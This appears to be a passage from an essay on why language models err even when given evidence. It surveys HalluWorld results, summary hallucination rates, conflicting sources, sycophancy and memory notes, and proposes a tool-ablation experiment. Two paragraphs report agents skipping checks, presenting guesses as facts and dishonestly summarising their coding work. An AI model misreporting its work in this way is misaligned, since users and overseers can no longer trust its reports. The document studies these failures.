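A model can also be wrong even when it has been given the evidence. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) measures this using test worlds in which a program always tracks the true state. In one, a model reads a log, typically 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, of an AI agent working at a computer's command line, and answers questions about it. GPT-5.4 wrote 529 questions based on records of what had actually changed on the computer, and the researchers kept only those it rated as hard.

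Some questions ask for a value in the log, and others ask for the latest version of something that changed several times. For about a fifth of them, the log doesn't contain enough information, so the right answer is that nobody could tell from it. These are the error rates for four of the thirteen models:

| Model | All questions | Reading a value | Tracking changes | Log doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
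| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 15.7% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 39.4% |
| GLM-5 | 26.3% | 34.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.5% | 57.1% | 49.1% | 73.1% |

The six models that reasoned before answering had overall error rates between 5.9% and 21.0%, and the other seven between 26.3% and 56.5%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because the first group could write up to 16,384 tokens per question and the second only 256. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is fairer. GPT-5.5 got 86.4% right without reasoning and about 95% with it, so reasoning helps, but by much less than the gap between the groups suggests.

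GPT-5.5 made about 31 mistakes, 24 of them on questions that can't be answered from the log. It nearly always found a fact that the log contained, but when the fact was missing, it still gave a definite answer almost a quarter of the time. Retrieval has the same weakness, because a long document on the right subject may make a model more likely to answer even if the fact isn't in it.

Summaries are a simpler test because the document contains everything the model needs. The software company Vectara counts how often a summary contains something that the document doesn't support. CodingFleet's *ai model hallucination rates 2026* gives rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. An unsupported statement may still be true, since the model could have learned it in training, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what a contract contains.

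Agents that can check their work don't always do so. Anthropic reviewed 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5 and found that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts (*Mythos 5 Failure Log*, 2026). When a model doesn't use an available tool, its answer is no better grounded than it would be without the tool, but the user may assume that the model used it.

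An agent can also run the check and then misreport the work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test in which Anthropic measured how often its models summarised their coding work dishonestly. The rate was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5 presumably had no better access to the facts about its own code, but it reported them honestly far more often.

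### Evidence that conflicts

Retrieved text sometimes contradicts what a model learned in training. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou altered facts such as drug doses in documents, then gave the documents to six models. The models often copied an altered figure even when they had answered correctly without the document. They did this less often when the figure was further from the truth, and when they had given their original answer a high probability.

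That habit is reasonable but imperfect. It protects the user from a misprint that multiplies a dose by a hundred, but not from one that raises it by a fifth. It also makes a model more likely to reject real news that is surprising. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, the first report would conflict with nearly everything in the training text about the capital and would look like a mistake. No fixed balance between memory and documents is right for both misprints and real news. A model needs to consider where a document came from, when it was written and whether the fact is one that changes often, like a fuel price, or stays the same, like the boiling point of water at sea level.

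Two pieces of evidence in the same prompt can also conflict. In HalluWorld's grid worlds, a model moves through rooms and sees objects directly. Some rooms also contain written notices, but under the rules, observation takes priority. Even strong models partly relied on a notice that contradicted what they could see. In a level where a river carries objects along, models repeated the positions on an old notice instead of working out how far the objects had drifted. In another case, even an accurate notice did harm, as Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes on 42.0% of a level's questions when a correct notice was present and on 28.4% when it wasn't.

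Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with chess. For most questions they showed models a diagram of the board, and in some trials they added a one-line description that swapped two of the pieces. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% when it was given the wrong description. That is still low, but all of these mistakes came on questions where the model also had the correct diagram.

### When the user is the only source

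In many conversations there is no search, so the only new evidence is what the user types. The philosopher Jessica Pepp suggests that a model may make contact with things in the world through such exchanges. Reynolds replies that the user did the perceiving, and that nothing in the exchange shows when the user was wrong. If the driver misreads €1.62 as €1.26 and types that, the model will calculate the cost of a full tank as €63.

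A user's objection is also evidence, but often weak. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Users object to 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, and those who object to a wrong answer always supply the right one. If the model always gives way, as sycophancy pushes it to do, it corrects 60 answers and spoils 90. That leaves 130 wrong answers, compared with 100 if it never gives way. Most of the objections are mistaken, but they are still a good reason to check the answer, so the model does better than either if it asks for a reason or looks the matter up.

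A user who repeats a claim three times usually hasn't checked the sign three times, so the repetition adds very little evidence. But each message adds text that agrees with the user, so more and more of the text the model predicts from supports the user's claim.

Models can do worse in long conversations even when everything the user says is correct. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues took tasks that models did well when one message contained all the details, and had a simulated user reveal those details over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models. The models tended to guess the missing details early and stick to their first attempt after the real details arrived. Those models are now old, and the missing information was mostly about what the user wanted, but the same thing could happen with facts if a model settles on a cause for a crash before the user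 mentions the error message.

### Whether models learn from use

As of late 2026, general-purpose chatbots don't change their weights during a conversation, so a user's correction lasts only while it stays in the context, the text the model receives with each request.

Memory features carry information from one session to the next. The programming agent Claude Code keeps notes about a project in files and loads them at the start of later sessions, and OpenAI offers developers a way to store a conversation and resume it. The weights stay the same, but a correction made on Monday can affect an answer on Friday. For practical purposes, this is a form of learning, though it is limited to one user or project and to what fits in the context.

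A stored note can also become outdated. If an agent writes that a test fails because the network is slow, later sessions will start from that explanation, and the agent may still blame the network after somebody has repaired it. Notes would be safer if each one included a date and the supporting evidence, so that the agent could recheck the claim in a later session.

Weight updates come more slowly. Developers train new versions on newer text, and some also use conversations from users who allow it. The code editor Cursor updates its autocomplete model from users' behaviour in large batches, as Javed mentioned, which is quicker but covers one narrow skill. Churilov's study shows that old errors can persist between updates. At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries had since removed. Anyone who consulted the registries would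 get the corrected information, but the models went on recommending the names.

### Does a new route help only where it supplies the missing fact?

Reynolds predicts that each added route will help only with the tasks that need it. This is almost certainly true of getting right answers to questions such as today's diesel price, because a model that receives nothing that depends on the price can only guess it. But the prediction is too strong for errors in general, since several of the 2026 results show errors falling when models received no new facts.

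GPT-5.5 made far fewer mistakes about the same logs when it reasoned first. Jung and Gonen's models rejected more invented terms when asked whether the terms existed. Asaria and colleagues' models made fewer errors by declining to answer when their own probabilities were low. In each case, a change in training or procedure helped the model make better use of information already in its weights or prompt.

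In an experiment resembling Held and Hein's kitten carousel, Liu and colleagues had models answer the same questions either while steering through a grid world or from a record of an identical route, so both conditions supplied the same observations. Steering often reduced errors for reasoning models, by as much as 13.2%, mainly on questions about causes and about what the model couldn't know. It increased errors on some tasks that required a long memory, perhaps because the model also had to decide where to go. Steering may help because the model has already worked out what each move should do, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

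Some failures therefore occur because the model lacks a fact, and others because it makes poor use of the facts it has. A tool can reduce the second kind while appearing to supply missing facts. For example, a model with a search engine might make fewer mistakes about prices only because it declines to answer when a search returns nothing. Researchers could test for this by giving a model a useless version of each tool, much as studies of verifiable rewards need a comparison with random rewards.

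Researchers could set up a small shop with a few hundred products and ask a model about the shop's written policies, the total cost of an order, and the number of boxes on a shelf right now. The same model would answer every question in separate runs with no tools, a search tool, a code interpreter, or a camera. In further runs, the search tool would return pages of the same length from another shop, and the camera would send pictures of another shelf. Every run would have the same token limit. Halfway through, the researchers would change some policies and move some boxes. They would count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and record whether the model used each tool and whether it received the fact it needed.

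If Reynolds is right, the camera should increase the number of right answers about the shelf but not about policy, and only the working tools should keep answers correct as the facts change. If the useless search tool reduced wrong answers as much as the real one, the improvement would come from the model being more cautious rather than knowing more. If the model received the fact and still answered wrongly, another source of facts would help little, and developers would do better to improve how the model uses the facts it has.
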